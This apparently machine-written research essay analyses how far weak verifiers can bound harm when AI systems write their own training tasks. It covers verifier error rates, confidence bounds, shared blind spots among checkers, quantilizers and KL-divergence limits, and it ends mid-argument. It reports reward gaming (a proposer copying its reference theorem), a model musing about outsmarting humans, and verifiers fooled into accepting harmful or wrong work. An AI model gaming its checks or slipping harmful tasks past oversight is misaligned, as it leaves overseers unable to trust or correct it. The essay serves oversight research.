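# Bounding harm from weak verifiers when AI systems set their own tasks

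## Systems that write their own training tasks, and what a verifier checks

In self-play, an AI system generates its own training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself repeatedly, with the rules of the game determining the winner. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models. A model writes problems, attempts them and learns from the results. The *proposer* writes the tasks and the *solver* attempts them, and one model often plays both roles.

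A *verifier* is any procedure, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a proposed task, answer or update. Self-play with self-written tasks depends on a verifier because no human has prepared the problems or the answers. Nobody reads most of the tasks before training on them begins, so if harmful tasks are screened out, the verifier usually does it. Here, a *harmful task* is one that a fully informed overseer would not allow the system to train on or carry out.

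Developers can often measure a verifier's error rate. It is harder to determine whether that rate also limits the probability that a system writes harmful tasks and trains on them. The answer depends first on what the verifier's designers built it to check.

### The Absolute Zero loop

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reason without any human-written problems. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, each task has a small Python program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of the task and has to supply the rest: the output (deduction), an input that would give the stated output (abduction), or the program itself (induction). A round of deduction or abduction goes as follows.

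1. The proposer receives six earlier tasks from a stored collection, with an instruction to write something different. It writes a new program and an input, say a function that sorts a list and returns the second element, with the list 4, 1, 3.
2. Python runs the program. If the proposal passes the checks, the output (here 3) becomes part of the task, and the task joins the collection.
3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks the answer.
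4. Training updates the model on the rewards from both roles, and the next round begins.

For induction, the proposer takes a program from the collection and writes a set of new inputs for it, along with a plain-language message to help the solver.

The proposer's reward depends on how hard the solver finds the task. The solver makes eight attempts, and *s* is the share that succeed:

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

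solver's reward = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. With eight attempts, the reward is highest, at 7/8, when the solver succeeds exactly once. There are also penalties of −0.5 for a wrong but well-formed response and −1 for a malformed one. A proposal that fails the Python checks counts as malformed, so training also pushes the proposer towards whatever the checks accept.

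The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which is 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people.

### What the Python check covers

A proposed program must pass three tests. It must run in Python without an error and return a value. It must avoid fifteen forbidden modules and functions. Two runs on the same input must give the same output, since a program that behaves randomly has no single correct answer. Zhao and colleagues impose no constraint on the message that accompanies an induction task.

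They call the ban on modules a check of "program safety", meaning safety for the computer that runs the code. The check is rough even for that purpose. They give shutil, a Python module that can delete whole directories, as an example of what to block, but their published list omits it. Banning several of the listed modules, such as random, datetime and time, seems to serve repeatability more than protection. They recommend using an outside service to run the code more safely.

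Passing these tests establishes that a task is valid, meaning that the program runs and has a definite answer. The comparison in step 3 establishes that the solver's answer is correct. Neither shows whether the task is harmful. For example, a function might rewrite a piece of malicious code so that a virus scanner no longer recognises it. The function only manipulates text, needs no forbidden module and returns the same result every time, so Python would correctly accept the task as valid. But a solver that learns to predict the function's output has practised disguising malware. The reward formulas don't take the program's purpose into account either, so the proposer would still receive 1 − s for this task.

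### The "uh-oh moment" and a forum question

Zhao and colleagues ran the same loop on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and some of its chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) worried them. In one they printed, from training step 132, the model was writing a task and proposed an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function, with the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment", reported several similar instances, and conceded that their work does not address how to manage self-improving systems safely.

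The passage is weak evidence of hostile intent. The proposer's instructions call for a puzzle that could serve as an IQ test for a "test subject", so a boast about outsmarting people is not far from the assignment, and the intended result was a puzzle function like the others. The passage is more useful for showing a limit of the screening, because the Python check runs the program without examining the reasoning that led to it. The verdict would have been the same even if that reasoning had been far more alarming.

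The episode prompted alapmi, an Effective Altruism Forum user, to ask alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, whether existing safety proposals extend to Absolute Zero. Conventional training from human or AI feedback shapes the rewards but takes the tasks as given, whereas in Absolute Zero the proposer that sets the tasks is part of the learner. The post named debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge; approval-based amplification, in which an overseer decides what to approve with the help of AI assistants; and games between a prover and a verifier. If none of these works, alapmi suggested, the proposer might need its own constraints to keep it open to correction.

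A copy on the forum LessWrong, titled *Absolute Zero*, drew several replies in 2025. One commenter expected supervision to change little, because current plans already treat the model as a black box and rely partly on planted test cases to catch bad behaviour. Another considered most coding tasks ethically neutral but worried that a proposer rewarded for difficulty might come to propose tasks the solver is reluctant to do. None of the replies answered the question as posed, since none mentioned debate or amplification by name.

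### Self-written tasks by late 2026

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop from short Python puzzles to long tasks in simulated environments, including AppWorld, where an agent operates applications for a fictional user. The proposer explores the environment, carries something out, and then describes what it did as a task. The state it reached serves as the answer key. On AppWorld, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.67% of the test tasks, compared with 62.65% when trained on human-written tasks. A filter rejects proposals that lack a task description, contain redundant subtasks, or mention an application or object the proposer had not encountered. It would therefore accept an instruction to delete every record in the user's account if the proposer had already done so itself.

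*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) does not even use a pretrained model. Two networks start from random weights. One writes programs that generate byte sequences, and the other learns to predict those sequences. Neither trains on natural data, yet prediction of natural data improves steadily as the computing budget grows.

*CompassPlay* (2026) instead changes the proposer's reward. It keeps the Absolute Zero loop for coding but favours tasks whose effect on the solver resembles that of a reference set, which added 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its prompt contained the theorem that served as its reference. By iteration 75, the proposer had learned to copy that theorem, and 96% of the eligible theorems were near-duplicates of it, many with only the names changed.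 The copies were provable, so Lean's verdicts were correct even though the theorems were not new. A penalty for similarity suppressed the copying, but someone had to notice the problem and write the penalty.

In other systems the verifier is no longer fixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from human judgment of every training example to a loop in which tasks, rewards, environments and model all adapt together. Absolute Zero keeps an ordinary Python interpreter as its verifier, but R-Zero, a later system, treats the majority vote among the solver's own answers as correct, and Self-Challenging agents write the code that checks their tasks. Yang and colleagues warn that a generator and a grader that adapt together can settle on conventions that are consistent with each other but not with anything outside the system.

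Companies also use AI systems to shape training data in looser ways. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* presents a coding model for laptops. The company developed the model's data and training recipes with help from its automated research system.

Benchmark gains may overstate how much ability self-play adds. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) compared Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with the models they started from. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts. At these sizes, training seems mostly to have made the models more likely to use abilities they already had. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because training could also make a model more likely to use a harmful ability that it rarely displays.

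### Generation, acceptance and the effect of training

Saying that a system "trained itself on something harmful" can conflate three events, each of which can happen without the next: the proposer generates a harmful task, the verifier accepts it, and training on it makes the model more harmful.

If the verifier rejects a harmful task, the solver never trains on it, although in Absolute Zero the penalty for the rejection still changes the proposer. An accepted task enters the collection whether or not it earned a reward, and it can return as an example for later proposals. Training on one bad task among thousands may have no detectable effect, but it can also change behavior well beyond that task. A commenter in the *Absolute Zero* discussion pointed to emergent misalignment, the finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehave in unrelated ways, such as advocating murder.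 A model can also become less safe without training on harmful tasks, and researchers have measured a decline in safety in models trained with Absolute Zero.

The verifier's error rates measure how often it wrongly accepts or rejects a task. Estimating how many harmful tasks get through also requires knowing how many the proposer writes, and determining how those tasks affect the model requires evidence about training.

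### Measuring a weak verifier

A *weak verifier* is less capable than the system it checks, so some harmful items look acceptable to it. A verifier can be weak for one job and strong for another. A Python interpreter is almost always right about what a program returns, but it cannot detect whether the program is harmful. *Scalable oversight* is the research field that asks how weaker supervisors can reliably supervise stronger AI systems, and it includes debate and amplification. Zhao and colleagues offer their method as an alternative to supervision by a weaker teacher, arguing that rewards from a real environment may be more reliable. This argument is persuasive for checking whether answers in code are correct. But an interpreter cannot judge harm, so that task still falls to a person or a model that may understand less than the system does.

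A few quantities describe how well a verifier performs. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 tasks, 10 of them harmful, and the verifier accepts 2 of the harmful tasks and 891 of the 990 harmless ones.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposal rate, p | Probability that a freshly proposed task is harmful, before any check | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| False acceptance rate, f | Probability that the verifier accepts a task, given that the task is harmful | 2/10 = 20% |
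| True acceptance rate, a | Probability that the verifier accepts a task, given that the task is harmless | 891/990 = 90% |
| Overall error rate, e | Share of all verdicts that are wrong: pf + (1 − p)(1 − a) | (2 + 99)/1,000 = 10.1% |
| Youden's index, J | a − f, which measures how well the verifier separates harmless from harmful tasks | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The verifier can accept a harmful task, as the Python check would accept the function that disguises malware, or it can reject a harmless one. An exercise in computing checksums fails the same check if it uses hashlib, which is on the forbidden list. Verifiers that check answers also make both kinds of error. Yang and colleagues cite AI judges that rewarded responses made up only of punctuation, and rule-based checkers that marked correct mathematical answers wrong because of an unfamiliar format. Of the 101 errors in the example, 99 are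 wrong rejections, which waste training material but let nothing dangerous through.

A J of zero means the verdicts carry no information. The same survey describes an example from SPELL, a system with an answer verifier. When the verifier learned only from its own majority votes, its errors could build up until it marked every answer correct. J was then zero because the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate.

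These numbers can change during training, because the harmful proposal rate p describes one version of the proposer, and f and a depend on the kinds of tasks that version writes. When Chae and colleagues sampled 800 questions from different stages of an Absolute Zero run, they found that the later ones were harder to solve, so a verifier tested on early proposals would have been checking different material by the end.

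## From error rate to harm probability for a fixed task writer

In the simplest case, the proposer does not change. Each new task is then an independent draw from the same distribution, so the harmful proposal rate p, the false acceptance rate f and the true acceptance rate a are constant. Training breaks this assumption by changing what the proposer writes, but the fixed case gives the basic formulas.

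### How much harm gets through

A harmful task enters training only if the proposer writes it and the verifier accepts it:

P(harmful and accepted) = pf

This product is the first term of the overall error rate, e = pf + (1 − p)(1 − a). The second term cannot be negative, so pf ≤ e. If the verifier is wrong on at most 2% of the proposer's tasks, then at most 2% of proposals are both harmful and accepted, whatever p is.

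If a training run keeps collecting tasks until it has enough, the harmful share of the accepted tasks matters more. The verifier accepts a fraction R = pf + (1 − p)a of all proposals, so

harmful share of accepted tasks = pf / (pf + (1 − p)a)

Take a verifier with f = 0.05 and a = 0.9, and 100,000 proposals from each of two proposers.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks proposed | 1,000 | 50,000 |
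| Harmful tasks accepted | 50 | 2,500 |
| Harmless tasks accepted | 89,100 | 45,000 |
| Acceptance rate, R | 0.8915 | 0.475 |
| Harmful share of accepted tasks | 0.056% | 5.3% |
| Overall error rate, e | 9.95% | 7.5% |

Passing this verifier divides the odds of harm by a/f = 18, from 1:99 to 1:1,782 for the first proposer and from 1:1 to 1:18 for the second. The verifier accepts fifty times as many harmful tasks from the second proposer, yet its overall error rate is lower for that proposer because it errs more often on harmless tasks than on harmful ones. So e is a valid upper bound on accepted harm but doesn't reliably indicate how much there is. A program that accepts everything would have an error rate of 1% with the first proposer but would accept all 1,000 harmful tasks instead of 50.

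The ceiling also holds only if e is measured on the mix of tasks that the proposer writes. If a test set has a different share q of harmful tasks, the verifier's error rate on it is at least qf, so f is at most that error rate divided by q. The example verifier has an error rate of 7.5% on a balanced test set, so f is at most 15%. On a test set with 1% harmful tasks, its error rate is 9.95%, which gives a limit of 995% and so doesn't constrain f.

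### Inferring how often the proposer writes harmful tasks

The verifier alone does not limit what the proposer generates, because it checks tasks only after they are written. A perfect verifier, with f = 0 and a = 1, keeps every harmful task out of training, but a proposer that writes harmful tasks half the time keeps writing them at that rate. This matters if the text of a task is itself dangerous, such as working malware in a log file.

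The verdicts can, however, help to measure p. Solving the formula for R gives

p = (a − R) / (a − f)

For the first proposer this is (0.9 − 0.8915)/0.85 = 0.01, as expected. Rogan and Gladen published an equivalent formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

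The denominator is Youden's index, J. When J is zero, R equals a for every value of p, so the formula becomes 0/0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's sampling distribution only for nonzero J.

The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point, because the formula divides any error in a or R by J. Suppose a = 0.9, f = 0.85 and p = 0.01, so that R = 0.8995. A developer who estimates a as 0.91 would then estimate p as 17.5% instead of 1%. Even with the better verifier in the table, the same error more than doubles the estimate, to 2.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes from earlier statistical work that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J². Halving J therefore makes the variance about four times as large.

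The limiting case, a gate that never rejects anything, has already occurred in a deployed system. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions from shipping. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. No correction can recover the true defect rate from such a gate's results, so its report of zero defects was not evidence of quality.

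### Estimating the false acceptance rate

The direct way to estimate f is to run the verifier on n tasks known to be harmful and count the number it accepts, x. The best single estimate is x/n. An exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives the range of values compatible with the count. For confidence 1 − α, its upper limit u solves

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summed from i = 0 to x

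where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. In other words, if f were as high as u, a count of x or lower would have a probability of only α/2. Suppose the verifier accepts 5 of 100 harmful test tasks. The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the first proposer in the table might get anywhere from 16 to 113 harmful tasks accepted, not exactly 50.

When the verifier accepts none of the n harmful tasks, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. A developer who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n (the "rule of three"). With this one-sided limit, 59 harmful tasks with no acceptances are enough to show that f is below 5%, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

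These limits assume that the developer fixed the verifier before looking at the results. Someone who tests 20 verifiers and deploys one with a clean record has to divide the 5% among all 20, which doubles the limit to about 6/n. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) measures the extra sampling this kind of choice requires in a related setting, where a developer picks the number of sampled answers after seeing accuracy at 64 settings. For 100 questions, 6,400 answers gave an unbiased estimate at every setting. To guarantee all the estimates at once to within about three percentage points, a standard exact-binomial design needed 192,000 answers and the paper's own method needed 79,133.

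Developers can use the same interval to bound how often a model produces harm in the first place. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bounded the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Random sampling gives an upper limit, but for a well-behaved model it usually finds no harmful replies and so gives a lower limit of zero. To raise the lower limit, they added a search. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a known probability for each, so its possible replies form a tree. The search uses the model's internal activations to choose branches that look likely to turn harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. That sum can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, so it is a certain lower bound even if the search was badly guided.

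Researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive. In one setting, the search put a lower bound of 6 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful reply, while sampling with the same budget gave only an upper bound of 4.9%. The search can therefore prove that harm is possible, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which still comes from ordinary sampling.

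### When the overseer cannot label the test set

Both bounds rely on a "safety oracle" that labels each output as harmful or harmless. Nazeri and colleagues treat access to one as a standard assumption. In three of their four experiments, the oracle was a list of three forbidden terms. One list flagged a reply that called Wi-Fi hacking illegal and unethical, because the reply also named Scapy, a general-purpose Python library for network traffic. The bound is exact for the probability of a flagged reply, but it bounds harm only to the extent that the flags are right.

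This problem is more serious when a weak overseer labels the test set. It labels harmful tasks as harmless if they look acceptable to it, so the measured f covers only the harmful tasks it can recognise. A larger test set would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this bias. Suppose the measured f is 5%, but the overseer can't recognise a fifth of all harmful tasks and the verifier accepts every one of those. The true rate is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 24%, and the first proposer in the table gets 240 harmful tasks accepted instead of 50.

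A model used as a judge cannot replace most of the missing labels either if it is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut the number of true labels required by more than half in this case.

One way around the problem is to build test items whose status is known from how they were made. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for correctness, with wrong solutions in place of harmful tasks. The paper's software, also called Veritas, has a language model write a verifier for a task before anyone has attempted it. To test the verifiers, the researchers cut or corrupted reference solutions. On 33 command-line tasks, the verifiers accepted 45% of the intact reference solutions and rejected 89% of the damaged ones that the official tests also reject. That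 makes a = 0.45 and f = 0.11, if a missing verdict counts as an error. Passing such a verifier divides the odds of a wrong solution by only about 4.

Benchmarks' official verifiers tended to err in the opposite direction, toward leniency, which raises f. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks, 36 of 106 verifiers gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the verifiers for 33 of 146 tasks rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss, and on average they caught only 53% of the near misses.

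Constructed items show only that a verifier can separate the examples somebody thought to build, and the researchers warn that real attempts by agents may be harder to judge. For a harmful-task filter, the relevant f is the one for the harmful tasks that this particular proposer writes.

### Trying again until the verifier accepts

A developer might hope to reduce harm by rejecting a task and asking for another until one passes. With a fixed proposer this does not lower the harmful share. The first accepted task is harmful with probability

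pf + (1 − R)pf + (1 − R)²pf + … = pf/R

which is the same share as before. More attempts make it likelier that some task passes, but no likelier that the task is harmless.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about code when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They used a benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For several models, wrong programs made up such a large share of those that passed that unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

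Part of this pattern follows from the formula, since a weaker model writes more wrong programs and so has a higher p. The researchers also found that weaker models tend to write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests, which would raise f. Fiedler offers more direct evidence that a verifier's error rates depend on whose work it checks. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, reusing error rates measured on one model for the other made the better model look worse with high confidence. The false acceptance rate therefore needs to be measured separately on each proposer's tasks.

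Retrying can even raise the harmful share of accepted tasks when some requests are harder than others. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of problems are easy, each attempt solves an easy problem 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With one attempt per problem, about 16% of accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, 28% are. Most easy problems get an accepted program on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where wrong programs are more common. The same could happen in a system that retries topic by topic, if harmless tasks are difficult to write for some topics.

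### Several checkers and shared blind spots

Unlike retrying, adding checkers can lower f. If k checkers make independent errors and all must approve, a harmful task passes with probability fᵏ and a harmless one with probability aᵏ. Three checkers with f = 0.05 and a = 0.9 would accept 0.0125% of harmful tasks and 73% of harmless ones. The first proposer in the table would then get about one harmful task accepted per 800,000 proposals.

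Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, proved a similar result for a more flexible rule. A generator writes an output, several copies of a language model vote on it, and the generator starts again if too few approve. The copies vote differently because there is randomness in how the model generates text. As the number of copies grows, the share that approves an output settles near that output's underlying approval rate. A threshold just below the highest approval rate of any safe output will then exclude outputs whose rates fall below the threshold. The failure rate falls exponentially as spending on voters rises.

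They tested the method with six checkers, stopping after 1,000 accepted outputs.

| Task | Failures without checkers | Predicted failures with checkers | Measured failures with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding to a correct mathematics answer when a user insists on a wrong one | 62% | 15.5% or 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Keeping a password secret | 22% | 2.2% or 4.2% | 3.2% |

The lower predictions assume that all bad outputs are equally likely to win approval, while the higher ones let the approval rate differ for each sampled output. Watts and Sokol state a threshold of four approvals out of six, but their formula gives the lower predictions only with a threshold of three.

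The proof assumes that the votes on any given output are independent and that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee the second assumption, because there are too many possible outputs. This is also the reason to doubt their extrapolation that failures could fall to one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. The extrapolation rests on at most 100 sampled outputs per task. By the rule of three, 100 samples cannot rule out a kind of bad output that occurs 3% of the time, and if the checkers always approved it, adding more of them would not help.

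An average false acceptance rate conceals this difference. With f = 5%, a verifier might accept any harmful task at random one time in twenty. Or it might have a *blind spot*, the same 5% of harmful tasks that it accepts every time. Requiring a task to pass three checks reduces the false acceptance rate to 0.0125% in the first case but leaves it at 5% in the second. A test that checks each item once gives the same result in both cases. Checking the same labelled items repeatedly distinguishes the two cases if the overseer can label items from the blind spot.

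Most verifiers probably have errors of both kinds. If a fraction b of harmful tasks lies in a blind spot common to all the checkers, and each checker accepts the remaining harmful tasks independently with probability g, then

combined false acceptance rate = b + (1 − b)gᵏ

The rate cannot fall below b, however large k is. With f = 5% and b = 2%, even a thousand checkers would accept at least 20 harmful tasks per 100,000 proposals from the first proposer.

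Zhang, Bai and colleagues found both kinds of error in their audit. A language-model judge gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks, which is random error. One official program compared five totals but never checked which customer a transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Rerunning the program would give the same verdict.

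The food-ordering system had a blind spot because its gate did not use the judge model's notes. The judge had noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Adding more judges to the same gate would not have changed what the gate caught.

Using different models does not fully solve the problem, because their errors overlap as well. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, k judges are worth k/(1 + 0.39(k − 1)) independent votes, so nine are worth about 2.2 and no number would be worth more than about 2.6. Many of the items were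 ambiguous, but difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the judges' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

It is also hard to detect a shared blind spot using only the checkers' own outputs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone cannot identify an error they all share, because it shifts the average without causing disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy that needs no labels. It counts the contradictions that models share, and since two contradictory answers cannot both be right, the count gives a lower bound on shared error.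 Errors that are consistent with one another are not counted, so the method can show that b is above zero but not that it is small. An upper bound on b requires labels from an overseer who can recognise the harm that all the checkers miss.

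## How far selection against the verifier can raise the harm probability

The formulas for a fixed proposer no longer hold once a person or a training process selects tasks that do well with the verifier. Selection can favour the harmful tasks that the verifier wrongly accepts, which raises both the harmful proposal rate p and the false acceptance rate f. Rates measured before selection still bound the harm probability if the new proposer stays close enough to the old one.

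We call the old proposer the *reference proposer* and write e₀ for the probability that it writes a harmful task that the verifier accepts. This is pf from the fixed case. If one task in 10,000 is harmful and the verifier accepts one harmful task in 100, e₀ is one in a million. How far selection can raise e₀ depends on how much the proposer may change and on how the developer measures the change.

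### A limit on each task

The strictest measure applies to every task separately. Suppose that no task is more than M times likelier under the new proposer than under the reference. Adding up over all the harmful tasks that the verifier accepts gives

new harm probability ≤ M·e₀

One common form of selection is *best-of-n*, in which the system draws n tasks from the reference and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. A task can be kept only if it is drawn, and its chance of appearing among n draws is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so M ≤ n. If e₀ is one in a million, best-of-100 gives a harm probability of at most 0.0001. The harm probability comes very close to this limit in the worst case, where the harmful tasks that get past the verifier also outscore all other tasks, so the system keeps one whenever it draws one.

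Retrying until the verifier accepts is usually milder, because it makes each accepted task only 1/R times likelier, where R is the acceptance rate.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed the effect of extra draws under both kinds of selection, with wrong answers in place of harmful tasks. With a yes/no check, accuracy can't exceed the share of correct answers among those accepted, as in the fixed case. If the system keeps the top-scoring answer, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers at the top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than that limit. A low average f is therefore weak evidence about best-of-1,000, where the result depends on a few extreme scores. Iyengar also proved that wrong acceptances lower the success rate by at most n times the average false acceptance rate, a bound that grows linearly with n, as n·e₀ does.

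### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilizers* as a safer alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times likelier and the rest drop to zero, so M = 1/q. Taylor's theorem covers any cost that is never negative:

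expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the reference

According to MIRI's *New paper*, the expected loss of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its reference distribution, and the expected loss of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. Expected loss equals harm probability when an accepted harmful task has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0.

The theorem holds for every cost function, so nobody has to know the true one. That generality also explains why quantilizing scores highest among strategies that respect the limit for every cost function. A cost function could put all the cost on any single action, so such a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The highest-scoring option is then to raise the probabilities of the top-scoring actions to that cap and drop the others, which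 is what quantilizing does.

The theorem is only useful if the reference behaviour is safe enough. For example, if e₀ is 1%, the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100%. Carey (2019) stated this premise formally in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* In Carey's model, true performance is the sum of an explicit score and a hidden part that the designer left out, and human demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the hidden part averages at least −k over them. If the hidden part is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its explicit score minus k/q.

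This guarantee no longer holds if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Rare, enormous benefits could then offset rare, enormous harms in the demonstrations, and a quantilizer might keep the harms but lose the benefits. Only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with misleading scores. In Hopper, the score rewarded a robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to move forward without falling. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three, and the quantilizers did better than those agents on the true objective. But only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the one game that met the theorem's conditions. One likely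 reason is that the quantilizer learned from a limited sample of the reference, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

The factor 1/q also applies to each decision separately. A 0.125-quantilizer can make an action 8 times more likely, so two independent decisions can make a particular pair of actions 64 times more likely. If the harm comes from the pair, as when two tasks are harmless separately but teach something dangerous together, the limit on expected harm is 64 times its value under the reference distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

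### A limit on average change

Developers who train language models usually limit change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new proposer P and a reference Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each task x has become, averaged over the tasks that the new proposer writes. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two proposers are identical.

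A limit of D nats also limits the harm probability. Sort all tasks into two groups, one for harmful tasks that the verifier accepts and one for everything else. Grouping outcomes can't increase the divergence, so the new harm probability h satisfies

h ln(h/e₀) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − e₀)) ≤ D

The terms h ln h + (1 − h) ln(1 − h) are never below −ln 2, and the term containing 1 − e₀ in the denominator is never negative once separated out. This leaves h ln(1/e₀) − ln 2 ≤ D, or

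h ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/e₀)

For e₀ = one in a million, ln(1/e₀) is about 13.8, so a limit of 5 nats gives a bound of (5 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 0.41. Solving the original inequality exactly gives almost the same bound. A proposer can reach the exact bound by making every accepted harmful task more likely by the same factor and scaling down the rest. The short formula overstates the bound when D is small, so the table uses the exact solution.

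| Limit on change | Highest harm probability, e₀ = one in a million | Highest harm probability, e₀ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| No task more than 100 times likelier | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.059 |
| KL divergence of 5 nats | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

A divergence budget limits rare harms poorly because the divergence needed to reach a given harm probability grows only with the logarithm of the harm's initial rarity. Raising an event's probability from e₀ to h requires roughly h ln(h/e₀) nats. If the harm is initially a thousand times rarer, the required divergence rises by only 6.9h nats, so the maximum harm probability under a 5-nat budget falls only from 0.41 to 0.27.

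The bound on harm probability depends heavily on how selection is measured. Best-of-100 makes no task more than 100 times likelier, so its KL divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But a different proposer with the same 4.6 nats could raise the probability of only the accepted harmful tasks, making them 380,000 times likelier and bringing the harm probability to 0.38. To guarantee a harm probability of at most 0.0001 by limiting KL divergence alone, a developer would have to keep the divergence to about 0.0004 nats.

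If nothing limits selection, a proposer can write only harmful tasks that the verifier accepts, so the harm probability can reach 1 whenever e₀ is above zero. This extreme is relevant to training because maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, as Korbak and Perez (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If the output with the highest reward is a harmful task that the verifier overrates, the model ends up writing that task every time.

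### What Catastrophic Goodhart proves

A harm probability does not reflect how severe each harm is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead examined what happens to average quality when a KL penalty is meant to limit the effect of a reward model's errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error.

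The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are *light-tailed*. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution whose average is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as close to zero as one likes.

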